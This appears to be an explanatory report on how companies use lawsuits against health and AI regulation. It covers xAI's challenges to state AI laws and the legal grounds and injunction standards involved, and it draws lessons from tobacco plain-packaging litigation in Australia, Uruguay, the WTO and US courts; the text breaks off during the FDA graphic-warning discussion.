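# Litigation as an industry tool against AI safety regulation, and how regulators prepare for it

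## How companies use courts against regulation

Companies and trade associations often sue to stop a new health or safety rule from a legislature or agency before it takes effect. In tobacco, food and alcohol cases, they have argued that a constitution, a higher government's law or a treaty forbids the rule. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have brought similar suits against American states since late 2025, and the US Justice Department has joined in.

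A company that sues over a rule may get it struck down. Even without a win, the suit can delay the rule for months or years while judges consider it, or make the rule so expensive to defend that the government narrows it or settles. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Tactics*, a reference page by researchers who monitor the industry and are critical of it, describes companies keeping governments in court for many years, often at great cost, particularly to poorer countries.

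A lawsuit against one government may also discourage others from copying its rule. This is usually called regulatory chill, which means dropping, weakening or postponing a rule because of the threat or cost of litigation. In October 2011 Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization, called tobacco companies' legal actions against Australia and Uruguay "scare tactics" meant to frighten other countries, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Legal Strategy*. Chan was alleging a motive, and the effect on other countries is much harder to measure because a ministry that quietly shelves a draft rule leaves no court record.

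Some of these suits deserve to succeed. In the 1970s New York's utility regulator banned all advertising that promoted electricity use, even for devices that might save energy, such as heat pumps, and it made no findings on whether they did. An electric utility sued, lost in three New York courts, and won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980). In a similarly mixed AI case, Elon Musk's company xAI is suing over Minnesota's ban on "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to the apps and to Musk, but argues that the ban had real problems because the legislature did not tailor it narrowly.

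Four kinds of state AI law are at issue. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their models' training data, and xAI sued over it in late 2025 (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). Colorado's AI Act targets algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. xAI sued over that law in April 2026, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Minnesota's nudification ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The fourth kind is the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which address catastrophic risks from the most capable general-purpose models and cover the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists frontier models among the six areas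 where most state AI regulation now falls.

### The stages of a suit

A company begins a suit by filing a complaint that names the law it is challenging and the legal grounds. A final ruling can take years, so the company usually moves early for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement of the law while the case is decided. If the law takes effect within days, the company may also ask for a temporary restraining order, which suspends enforcement until the judge can hear the injunction motion. Whoever loses on the injunction can appeal immediately. Meanwhile, the government may ask the judge to dismiss the suit. If the suit survives, the two sides exchange evidence and the judge gives final judgment, with or without a trial, which the loser can appeal.

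The Minnesota case went from complaint to appeal in less than six weeks, which shows how fast the early stages can move. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI filed its complaint on July 27, 2026 and its motion on July 29. The judge refused a restraining order on July 31, the day before the law took effect, and refused the preliminary injunction on September 4. When xAI appealed that same day, the judge had not yet discussed whether the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

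The company also has to choose between a facial challenge, which claims that the law is invalid in general, and an as-applied challenge, which contests only the law's use against that company. Suits filed before a law takes effect tend to be facial, because nobody has applied the law yet. A facial challenge is harder to win, but a win is worth more. In speech cases, the company has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, which means arguing about companies and products other than its own.

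### What an injunction requires, and whom it protects

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) sets out the standard test for a preliminary injunction in federal court. The judge asks whether the challenger is likely to win the case, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm (harm that a later judgment could not undo) without the injunction, whether the balance of hardships favours it, and whether the injunction would serve the public interest.

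*Winter* concerned naval sonar and whales, but two parts of the ruling matter for regulators. The justices required that irreparable harm be likely, where lower courts had accepted a mere "possibility". They also ruled for the Navy without deciding who was right about the underlying law, because the Navy's need to train outweighed even near-certain harm to the plaintiffs' interests. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case could make up for a weaker showing of harm. The Navy was helped by sworn statements from senior officers and a tradition of judicial deference to military judgment, and a state AI office should not count on similar help. A state can still win on the same factors. In Minnesota, the judge reasoned that a company does not seem to face immediate harm if it waits nearly three months after a law's signing and then asks for relief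 three days before the law takes effect. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state.

Companies have a good reason to frame their complaints around speech. Since *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable injury, so a speech claim that looks legally strong often satisfies the second factor as well. The Minnesota ruling shows that it does not always do so.

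Until recently, one company's injunction could sometimes block a law for a whole industry. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended this in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). Three district judges had each barred the government from applying an executive order on birthright citizenship to anyone. The Court held that such universal injunctions likely exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789, because English and early American courts of equity granted nothing like them. An injunction may go only as far as needed to give each plaintiff "complete relief". The same reasoning applies to state laws, so if xAI won its Minnesota appeal and got an injunction, the state could still enforce its ban against every other nudification service.

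The limit has gaps:

- Complete relief for one party can help others incidentally. SCOTUSblog gives the example of an order to end a nuisance, which benefits the neighbours as well.
- Class actions remain open. Within weeks a New Hampshire judge certified a class of affected children and protected all of them, as Just Security reported.
- The Court left undecided whether judges may still cancel a federal agency's rule outright under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs federal rulemaking.
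- It also declined to say whether an organization can get relief for members it has not named in the complaint. For trade associations this may be the gap that matters most.

An appeals court's reasoning binds the trial courts below it, so a rival that took no part in the first lawsuit can rely on that reasoning when it files its own.

### What delay is worth

A company deciding whether to sue can put a rough price on delay:

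value of delay = (profit protected per month × months of delay × chance of obtaining the delay) − legal costs

In a hypothetical case, a rule would cut a company's profit by $5 million a month. Its lawyers think a suit would cost $4 million and have a one-in-four chance of delaying the rule for 18 months. The delay would protect $90 million in profit, so a one-in-four chance of getting it is worth $22.5 million, or $18.5 million after legal costs. The suit would be worth filing even if the company had no chance of winning the case in the end, as long as the chance of delay was above about 4.4% ($4 million divided by $90 million).

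The two chances are linked, because a judge who grants an injunction has to find that the company will probably win. A hopeless case should therefore seldom get one, and the one-in-four figure is too generous for a very weak suit. But judges disagree, especially where the law is unsettled, and an appeals court may take a long time to correct a mistaken injunction. A company can also get a delay without any ruling. In the Colorado case, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI agreed to hold its injunction motion until the state had finished writing its detailed rules, and the state agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court had decided that motion.

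Delay alone is much less likely to justify a lawsuit when a rule is cheap to follow. If a reporting duty costs the same company $100,000 a month, even a guaranteed 18-month delay would save only $1.8 million, less than half the legal bill. Many AI disclosure laws are probably closer to this case than to the first one. A developer that sues over such a law anyway must have a reason the formula leaves out. It may believe it will win, want to protect a valuable secret that the report would expose, or want to discourage other states from passing the same law. *CASA* also makes suing alone less attractive, because the company now pays the whole bill for a pause that covers only itself. This gives companies more reason to share the cost through a trade association.

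The formula also leaves out the harm that the rule would have prevented during the delay, most of which falls on others, not the company. The judge is supposed to weigh that harm when considering the balance of hardships and the public interest, but can do so only if the government has evidence ready within the few weeks that an injunction motion takes.

### The legal grounds

xAI's suits against California and Minnesota both invoke the First Amendment. A judge first has to decide whether the law regulates speech at all, or only conduct that happens to involve some. A 2019 paper by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns that the line is hard to draw and that the Supreme Court has not often saved a law by calling its subject conduct. If the law does regulate speech, the judge applies one of three main tests, and the choice of test often settles the case. Compelled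 disclosure, a legal duty to publish or report information, can fall under any of them.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the law fails if a less speech-restrictive option would serve that interest. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains that this test usually applies to laws that single out speech by its content, and that courts presume such laws unconstitutional. This is why xAI challenges Minnesota's ban as a content-based restriction.

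The *Central Hudson* test, from the New York electricity case, covers commercial speech such as advertising. If the speech is lawful and not misleading, the government needs a substantial interest in restricting it, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. New York's rule failed only the last requirement. Tobacco companies have also used the test. Teaching American History's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* notes that the Supreme Court applied it in 2001 against Massachusetts limits on tobacco advertising near schools.

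The lenient *Zauderer* test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a lawyer's newspaper advertisements. It allows a government to compel a factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosure, such as a calorie count on a menu, if the duty is reasonably related to a sufficient interest and not unduly burdensome. Most courts apply the test beyond the prevention of deceptive advertising, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., confined it to voluntary advertising, in a ruling that the *Harvard Law Review* examined in its comment on *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2016). A safety framework, an AI developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, is not an advertisement, so on that court's view a law that compels one would have to pass a harder test.

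Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to work against state AI laws, and by January 9, 2026 the Justice Department had set up a task force to sue over those that it considers preempted or otherwise unlawful (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). But a preemption claim must rest on federal law, and an executive order that announces a policy is a much weaker basis than a statute. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill that would provide such a statute by banning state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

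The dormant Commerce Clause stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce, even when Congress is silent. *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, a legal memo for the industry group American Innovators Network, discusses how the doctrine might apply to state AI laws. The main obstacle for challengers is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is tied to interstate commerce differently from pork. This is an advocate's argument, and a court that accepted it would still have to explain why software companies should be spared the kind of heavy out-of-state burden that farmers had to bear.

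A regulatory taking is a rule that destroys so much of a property's value that the government owes the owner compensation. Trade secrets count as property, and publication destroys them, so a takings claim is well suited to challenging disclosure laws. The company must also prove the harm. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that in the dispute over California's training-data law, the court wanted specific evidence of harm to trade secrets and would not accept generalized allegations.

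A company can challenge a law as too vague under the constitutional guarantee of due process. People must be able to tell what a law forbids, and officials must not be free to decide that for themselves as they enforce it. A statute that fined developers for releasing an "unsafe" model without defining the word would invite such a challenge.

Companies can challenge agency rules, but not statutes, on two further grounds. First, an agency has only the powers that a legislature has given it, and a rule outside those powers is void even if it is good policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the Food and Drug Administration's first tobacco rules because Congress had not given the agency authority to issue them. Second, a court can set aside a federal rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible explanation. An AI regulator would be vulnerable to this challenge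 if it set a computing-power threshold without answering comments showing that smaller models posed the same danger.

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor sues a government before a private tribunal instead of a national court, under a treaty that protects investments. Philip Morris did this to both Uruguay and Australia over cigarette packaging. If the investor wins, the tribunal generally awards money and leaves the law in force, so the pressure on the government comes from the size of the possible award and the cost of the defence. Disputes under trade agreements are usually between governments, so a company that wants one has to persuade a government to bring it.

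## Plain tobacco packaging before three kinds of court

In April 2010 Australia's government announced that it would remove branding from cigarette packs. Parliament passed the Tobacco Plain Packaging Act in November 2011, and the law has applied since December 2012 (Liberman, 2018, *Australia delivered third resounding legal victory in plain packaging laws*). It requires packs to be a matt, drab dark brown, with a large health warning and the brand name in small plain type. Australia was the first country to require this, according to Pursuit's *Nothing plain about plain packaging* (2018).

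Tobacco companies and four foreign governments challenged the Act in Australia's High Court, before an investment tribunal and at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Australia won all three cases, the last in June 2020. The Act stayed in force throughout, so the companies gained no delay in Australia. Any benefit to them lay in the chance of compensation or in how other governments acted while the cases were pending.

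### The High Court and the saving clause

British American Tobacco (BAT) sued on 1 December 2011, the day the Act received royal assent, and JT International, which sells Camel cigarettes, followed two weeks later. Section 51(xxxi) of the Australian constitution requires "just terms", in practice fair compensation, whenever a federal law acquires property. The companies argued that the Act acquired their trade marks, pack designs, copyright, patents and goodwill without compensation.

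In the High Court of Australia's *JT International SA v Commonwealth of Australia* (2012), six of the seven judges ruled for the government. The government argued that a trade mark only gives its owner a right to stop other people using it, so a ban on using it takes nothing from the owner. BAT called this formalistic, and Chief Justice Robert French agreed up to a point, because a right to exclude others has no substance if the law prohibits all use. He was willing to call the Act a taking, but the constitution refers to acquisition, which he treated as different. A taking is defined by what the owner loses, while an acquisition requires somebody to receive property, however slight. The Act left the companies worse off without giving the government or anyone else a property interest.

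The companies replied that the government had gained the space on the pack, which it was filling with health warnings, or at least control of the pack. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *JT International SA v. Commonwealth of Australia*, Justice Dyson Heydon accepted the control argument and dissented. The majority thought that clearing space for a public message gave nobody anything the law would recognise as property.

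The government had pleaded a long list of studies on why plain packs should reduce smoking. The judges did not need them because they could answer the property question without a trial. That helps explain why the court announced its decision on 15 August 2012, less than nine months after BAT filed and before the packs had to change. It ordered the companies to pay the government's costs. Because the case was decided on the property question, other countries can borrow less from it. For example, under American takings law, an owner can sometimes win even when the government gains nothing. A trade-secret claim against an AI disclosure law would start from the point on which the tobacco companies had already won.

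Parliament had also prepared for a loss in court. Section 15 of the Act is a saving clause, under which the Act does not apply wherever it would acquire property without just terms. If a court found that the trade-mark ban did this, companies could go on using their marks, subject to any conditions in the regulations, and the requirements that did not acquire property would stay in force.

BAT also attacked the clause, arguing that parliament had handed its job to the courts because nobody could know what the Act made criminal until a judge decided what counted as an acquisition. The court disagreed and treated section 15 as a specific version of the severability rule that Australia already applies to federal statutes. The clause did nothing to discourage the suits, though. Both companies asked first for a declaration that section 15 exempted their own packs and, if that failed, for a ruling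 that the Act was invalid.

Section 28 protected the companies' trade mark registrations. Under ordinary Australian law, a company can lose a trade mark that it does not use for three years, and the registrar must refuse a mark whose use would be illegal. Without an exception, the companies could have lost the marks themselves because of plain packaging, which would have made their complaint much stronger.

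BAT was also pursuing a separate freedom-of-information case to obtain government documents from the 1990s, according to The Conversation's *Big tobacco crashes at first legal hurdle on plain packaging*. A ministry that expects a lawsuit should also expect the industry to seek its old files.

### The arbitration over a company's new address

Philip Morris supported BAT in the High Court and made its own claim under a 1993 investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Its Hong Kong subsidiary, Philip Morris Asia, served Australia with a notice of arbitration on 21 November 2011, the day parliament passed the Act. The subsidiary claimed that Australia had expropriated its intellectual property, as IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights* explains. Packaging News' *Plain packaging stoush comes to a bitter end* reports that it demanded repeal of the law or at least US$4.2 billion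 in damages.

The Hong Kong company had owned the Australian business for only nine months. The Philip Morris group had decided on the restructuring that transferred ownership in September 2010, after the government's announcement, and completed it in February 2011. Australia asked the tribunal to dismiss the case on three grounds before reaching the merits. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015) addresses each in turn.

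Australia first argued that it had never properly admitted the investment, because Philip Morris had not disclosed its real purpose when it applied for approval. The tribunal rejected this. The Australian treasury had written in February 2011 that it had no objection to the restructuring. The government said officials would have referred the application to the treasurer had they known that treaty protection was the aim. The tribunal thought this sounded like an admission of a defect in the government's own procedures, since the treaty was public and the government knew that Philip Morris meant to challenge plain packaging.

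The second objection was that the dispute already existed when the Hong Kong company became the owner. The tribunal rejected that as well, because no treaty breach could have occurred before parliament passed the Act, and by then the company was already the owner.

The third objection succeeded. The tribunal accepted that companies may restructure to gain treaty protection against general future risks, but held that doing so to gain protection for a specific dispute that is already foreseeable is an abuse of rights. Philip Morris argued that foreseeability required a very high probability, but the tribunal adopted a lower threshold, "a reasonable prospect" that the disputed measure would materialise.

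Some facts supported Philip Morris. Between the announcement and the restructuring, Australia changed its prime minister and held an election that produced a minority government. The tribunal answered that the government had never withdrawn its plan, and that a different rule for minority governments would be unfair to countries whose elections tend to produce them. It then looked for some other business reason for the restructuring. Philip Morris had mentioned tax, among other reasons, but did not call the decision-makers as witnesses or produce an internal memo that made the business case in enough detail. On 17 December 2015 the three arbitrators unanimously dismissed the claim.

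The award contains no finding on whether plain packaging breaches an investment treaty. Philip Morris complained about this, according to IAReporter's *Australia prevails in arbitration with Philip Morris over tobacco plain packaging dispute*, and the complaint has some merit. A company that had held its Australian business through Hong Kong since 2005, for example, could have brought the same claim and overcome this objection. The practical lesson for other governments was that a clear public announcement, with a published timetable, set the date after which a company could no longer restructure to gain a treaty's protection.

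The tribunal fixed the costs in March 2017 but redacted the amounts. The press guessed that they were as high as A$50 million (The Irish Times, *Philip Morris to pay millions to Australia on failed plain packaging case*). A freedom-of-information request revealed the actual amounts in 2019. *When even winning is losing* (Ranald, 2019) reports that Australia had spent almost A$24 million on outside lawyers and the arbitration itself, and would get back only half.

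Australia recovered only half its costs, although the tribunal had called the case an abuse. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award Regarding Costs* explains why. The loser normally pays, and the arbitrators thought that a state facing an abusive claim should in principle not bear the cost of defending itself. But Australia's failed objection about admission had needed its own experts and taken up much of the hearing, and without it the case would have been shorter and cheaper. Philip Morris also pointed out that Canada had never claimed more than US$4.5 million in such a case, and the United States never more than US$3 million.

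Accounts of the dispute often cite a larger figure. Tobacco Reporter's *Plain-packs defense costly* (2018) reports that outside providers invoiced the health department for A$38,984,942.97 up to October 2016. The government later explained that this covered all three forums. The invoices stop well before the WTO ruled, so the full cost of defending the Act was presumably higher.

### The evidence at the WTO

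Of the three forums, only the WTO required Australia to show that plain packaging works. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia brought the complaints, and Ranald writes that tobacco companies helped them. WTO panels set up in 2013 and 2014 issued a single report on 28 June 2018 that rejected every claim. Cuba and Indonesia accepted the result, but Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed to the Appellate Body and lost on 9 June 2020.

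The most important claims were that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, which would breach the agreement on technical barriers to trade, and that it "unjustifiably" encumbered the use of trade marks, which would breach the agreement on intellectual property. The complainants had the burden of proving each claim.

Australia had begun building its evidence before the announcement. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty suggested in 2008 that countries consider plain packaging, and a government health taskforce recommended it in June 2009. One of the Act's stated purposes is to give effect to that treaty. The health department also took expert advice on the design and had a market research firm, GfK Bluemoon, test packs on smokers. The tests, which led to the choice of drab brown, were meant to find the combination that looked least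 attractive and made the warnings most noticeable.

Officials also arranged a tracking survey of smokers and recent quitters, which began in April 2012, months before the new packs appeared, to give researchers a baseline. It measured the steps by which plain packs were supposed to work, such as whether smokers found their pack less appealing, noticed the warnings more, or thought about quitting. If smoking fell too slowly to show up in the data, Australia could at least show changes in those earlier steps.

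The health department's 2016 post-implementation review estimated the effect on smoking. Tasneem Chipty, an economist who was also one of Australia's experts at the WTO, compared smoking rates in the 34 months before and after the change, using a large commercial survey that interviews Australians throughout the year. Her statistical model allowed for other influences such as tobacco taxes. Average prevalence had fallen from 19.4% to 17.2%, and Chipty attributed 0.55 percentage points of that fall, about a quarter, to the new packaging.

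That estimate deserves some caution. Every smoker in Australia got the new packs at about the same time, so there was no untreated group for comparison. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model accounts for taxes and the existing decline in smoking. It also combines the effects of two changes, because the minimum size of the warning rose from 30% to 75% of the front of the pack when the branding disappeared. No analysis of national smoking rates could cleanly separate the two effects.

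The complainants' experts challenged all of this. The exhibit list in the WTO Appellate Body's report, *Australia* (2020), includes systematic critiques of the earlier studies, several rounds of competing statistical analysis, and rebuttals to the rebuttals that continued into February 2016. A regulator can't count on one good evaluation to end the argument.

The panel concluded that plain packs "are apt to, and do in fact, contribute" to reducing tobacco use, as quoted in Tobacco Control Laws' *Australia* (2020). It reached this view by treating plain packaging as part of a set of measures that also included taxes, advertising bans, public campaigns and the larger warnings. Mondaq's *High Court of Australia rejects plain packaging challenge* notes that the government had presented the Act from the start as one of several measures meant to cut the smoking rate to 10% by 2018.

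The approach had a precedent in an earlier case about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres. The Appellate Body had accepted that a health or environmental policy may consist of interacting measures whose separate effects are hard to isolate and may take years to appear. If a government had to prove the effect of each measure alone, opponents could attack a policy piece by piece even if it worked as a whole. The measures may also depend on one another. A warning is easier to notice on a pack with no logo, and an advertising ban is incomplete while the pack still works as an advertisement.

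This reasoning could lead a panel to uphold a useless measure because it was adopted alongside useful ones. The panel limited that risk by asking for evidence on the packs themselves, including research on their appeal and on the warnings. It did not require a precise figure for the packs' separate effect on smoking.

The complainants also proposed alternatives: higher taxes, a minimum purchase age of 21, better public campaigns, and a system in which officials would vet each pack design in advance. The panel held that none of these would contribute as much as plain packaging, although it had found that each could make a meaningful contribution. *Australia*, the WTO's one-page summary of the dispute, explains that the Appellate Body corrected this error. The correction did not change the outcome because the alternatives were no less restrictive of trade.

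That last point applies only to harmful products. Plain packaging restricts trade mainly by getting people to buy fewer cigarettes, and any alternative that cut smoking equally well would cut imports too. A regulator could seldom use this argument to defend an AI rule challenged under a digital trade clause, because most AI safety rules do not aim to reduce use of the product.

The Appellate Body also found that the panel had compromised the complainants' right to due process by the way it relied on two statistical problems when reviewing the competing analyses. One problem was that explanatory variables can move together, so that a model cannot tell their effects apart. The other was that trends over time can make unrelated series look connected. The Appellate Body let the finding stand because it judged the rest of the evidence strong enough. One member wrote separately that the Appellate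 Body had not needed to decide the appeals about the packs' contribution.

On trade marks, the Appellate Body held that the treaty gives owners a right to stop others using their marks but no positive right to use them. A similar argument had failed to persuade the Australian chief justice, but it succeeded here because the treaty's wording is different.

### Uruguay and the merits

Unlike Australia, Uruguay got a ruling on the substance of the dispute. In 2008 it limited each cigarette brand to a single presentation, so Philip Morris could keep selling Marlboro Red but not Marlboro Gold. The health ministry believed that lighter-coloured variants led smokers to think some cigarettes were safer. In 2009 Uruguay increased the size of health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of the pack. Philip Morris filed for arbitration in February 2010 under a treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland,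 where the company had its regional headquarters.

The tribunal rejected all the claims in its award of 8 July 2016. It rejected the expropriation claim partly because the company still had its brand on the remaining 20% of the pack and a profitable business in the country. It also relied on the police powers doctrine, under which a state does not owe compensation for an investor's losses from a good-faith, non-discriminatory and proportionate measure that protects public health.

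Philip Morris also claimed that Uruguay had acted arbitrarily and so denied it fair and equitable treatment. The company pointed out that Uruguay had done little research of its own on either rule and had almost no record of how it had chosen them. Two of the three arbitrators, Piero Bernardini and James Crawford, did not hold this against Uruguay. They gave the government wide latitude on public health and accepted written submissions supporting the measures from the World Health Organization and its regional office for the Americas. They reasoned that a small country with limited resources could rely on the international evidence gathered under the tobacco treaty instead of repeating the studies itself. They also did not require proof that the single-presentation rule had worked, as long as it was a reasonable attempt to deal with a real problem when Uruguay adopted it.

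Gary Born, the third arbitrator, agreed about the 80% warnings but dissented on the single-presentation rule. Neither the tobacco treaty nor its guidelines called for such a rule, and no other country had one. The rule also banned variants that misled nobody but still let a company sell a similar cigarette under a different brand name. Born thought the majority had deferred so much that it hardly tested the measure. He also found a denial of justice because two of Uruguay's highest courts had read the same tobacco statute inconsistently and left the company no way to resolve the conflict.

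The dissent is the more useful guide for a regulator with a new kind of rule. All three arbitrators upheld Uruguay's warnings, which had an international consensus behind them. The single-presentation rule was Uruguay's own invention and had a thin record, and one of the three arbitrators voted against it. Most AI safety rules are closer to the single-presentation rule, because AI regulators don't yet have anything like the decades of agreed evidence on tobacco.

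Philip Morris had asked for US$22 million plus interest, and the tribunal thought it "fair and reasonable" for the company to bear most of the costs, according to IELP Blog's *ISDS Tobacco Litigation Costs* (2017). Philip Morris had to pay the tribunal's fees and US$7 million of Uruguay's legal bill of about US$10 million. It had also spent about US$17 million on its own case, a lot for a US$22 million claim that it might well lose. The company may have hoped to get Uruguay's rules changed or to discourage other governments, and the figures are consistent with either motive.

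Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay for Uruguay's defence, and Ranald argues that the country could not have defended the case without that money. Some evidence supports this. In mid-2010, a few months after Philip Morris filed, Uruguayan ministers were publicly considering softer versions of both rules, and they held firm after the foundation offered to help. In March 2015 Bloomberg's foundation and the Gates Foundation set up the Anti-Tobacco Trade Litigation Fund, with an initial US$4 million for low- and middle-income countries facing trade or investment challenges to their tobacco laws. That would have covered less than half of Uruguay's bill, but a credible offer of money may be enough to make governments less afraid of a threatened lawsuit.

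### Whether other countries waited

Ranald writes that the Philip Morris case deterred other countries from copying Australia, but names no such country and offers no evidence. New Zealand is the best-documented example. In February 2013 Tariana Turia, the associate health minister, announced that the country would introduce plain packaging, but said the cabinet would watch the legal cases against Australia and might delay the law until they were settled. The bill had its first reading in February 2014. Parliament passed it in September 2016, nine months after the tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim, and the new packs arrived in March 2018.

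This is unusually good evidence because a minister gave litigation as a reason for possible delay before the delay happened, so there is no need to infer the motive from the dates. The delay may also have meant that more people smoked. If the Australian estimate of a 0.55 percentage point reduction applied to New Zealand's roughly 3.7 million people aged 15 and over, plain packs with larger warnings would have meant about 20,000 fewer smokers. Applying one country's estimate to another is crude, but it gives a sense of scale.

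It is harder to say how much of the delay the lawsuits caused. Turia belonged to a small party that supported a larger and less enthusiastic governing party, and she left parliament in 2014, so the bill might have moved slowly anyway. New Zealand also went ahead in 2016 although the WTO case was still open. The investor claim, which demanded billions, probably worried ministers more, and once it had ended they were willing to accept the remaining risk. Waiting for a neighbour's test case can also be sensible, since New Zealand learned a good deal about its legal position at Australia's expense. None of this shows that Philip Morris sued Australia to slow New Zealand down.

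Britain's government also paused plain packaging in 2013, but it said it wanted to see evidence from Australia on whether the packs worked. The timing of a pause is therefore weak evidence that litigation caused it. The government commissioned a review and then introduced the measure on 20 May 2016, four years before the WTO's final ruling. By the time of that ruling, many countries had adopted plain packs, according to the UK Government's *UK Statement to the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2020). The suits did not stop the policy from spreading, though they may have slowed it.

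Several of the countries that moved early could easily afford a legal defence. Regulatory chill, if it occurs, should be worst in countries with small legal budgets and no neighbour to run the test case, and those governments are the least likely to announce a plan and then explain in public why they dropped it. Uruguay's wavering in 2010 is a rare visible example, and it was visible only because Uruguay had already adopted its rules. A better test would compare how quickly similar countries with and without exposure to investment claims adopted plain packaging, and would check the result against cabinet papers. Without that, New Zealand's experience supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that a pending case against one country contributed to a delay of perhaps two years in another, which acted soon after the largest financial threat had gone.

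## American cigarette rules: agency power, warning labels and trade secrets

American cigarette packs still carry only the small text warnings that Congress wrote in 1984. In 2009 Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add large colour pictures of the harm smoking does. The FDA has written two rules to do so, and tobacco companies have blocked both in court, the first on free-speech grounds and the second over procedure and the limits of the agency's power. The FDA had lost a broader tobacco rule in 2000 because Congress had not yet given it authority over tobacco. A Massachusetts law on cigarette ingredients failed because publishing the recipes would have destroyed the companies' trade secrets.

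### Whether the FDA could regulate tobacco at all

In 1996 the FDA issued a rule limiting how companies could sell and advertise tobacco, especially to minors. The agency relied on a 1938 statute that covers drugs and medical devices, reasoning that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it. Seth Waxman, who defended the rule for the government before the Supreme Court in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, said the rule followed the most extensive rulemaking in the agency's history.

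Despite that work, the Supreme Court ruled for the companies by five votes to four in March 2000. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2000), in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, accepted that smoking kills thousands of Americans prematurely each year, so the quality of the FDA's evidence was not the issue. She argued that the 1938 statute lets the FDA allow a device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had found cigarettes dangerous, so if they were devices, it would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, and throughout that time the FDA had said it had no authority over them.

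Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the statute's definitions fit cigarettes, and that the FDA could choose a remedy short of a ban because a sudden ban might drive addicted smokers to a black market and do more harm than regulation. His argument about the text is good, but the majority thought that Congress would not have given the agency so large a decision in such indirect language.

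Congress fixed the problem with the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco. The Act also replaced the safety test, which no cigarette could pass, with a test of whether a rule is appropriate for protecting public health. It opened with 49 findings on subjects such as addiction among children and the effects of advertising, and it required the FDA to reissue most of the 1996 rule, which the agency did in 2010. The lack of authority had delayed the rule by 14 years, and more research by the agency would not have shortened the delay.

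O'Connor's point about indirect language later developed into the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied it by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where the Environmental Protection Agency had used a general clause in an old statute to push electricity generation away from coal.

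When a statute was ambiguous in more ordinary ways, federal judges had for 40 years accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

These two decisions make it much riskier for an agency to rely on a vague mandate. Suppose Congress told an agency to "promote the safe development of AI", and the agency then required developers to get a licence before training a large model. Under the old approach, its lawyers could have argued that this was a reasonable reading of the statute. Now they would have to persuade a judge that it was the best reading, and the statute would probably have to authorise licensing in clear words. Judges still defer to federal agencies on questions of fact and on choices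 that a statute expressly leaves to the agency. *Loper Bright* doesn't control how state courts treat state agencies.

### The first set of pictures

The 2009 Act listed nine warnings, such as "Cigarettes cause cancer", and gave the FDA two years to pair them with colour graphics. The words and picture together would fill the top half of the front and back of each pack, and at least a fifth of each advertisement. The companies quickly challenged the Act itself, but a federal appeals court upheld the warning requirement in March 2012. By then the FDA had chosen its pictures, and a second suit challenged them.

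The D.C. Circuit's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012) describes how the FDA chose the pictures for its new cigarette warnings. The FDA began with 36 candidates and ran an internet study of 18,000 people. Some participants saw the new words with pictures, while a control group saw the same words in the existing format on the side of the pack. The FDA asked whether people intended to quit and whether they had learned anything. It also measured whether a warning was "salient", defined partly as making viewers feel "depressed", "discouraged" or "afraid". Each participant saw a warning only once, and the FDA conceded that it could not draw firm conclusions about long-term effects.

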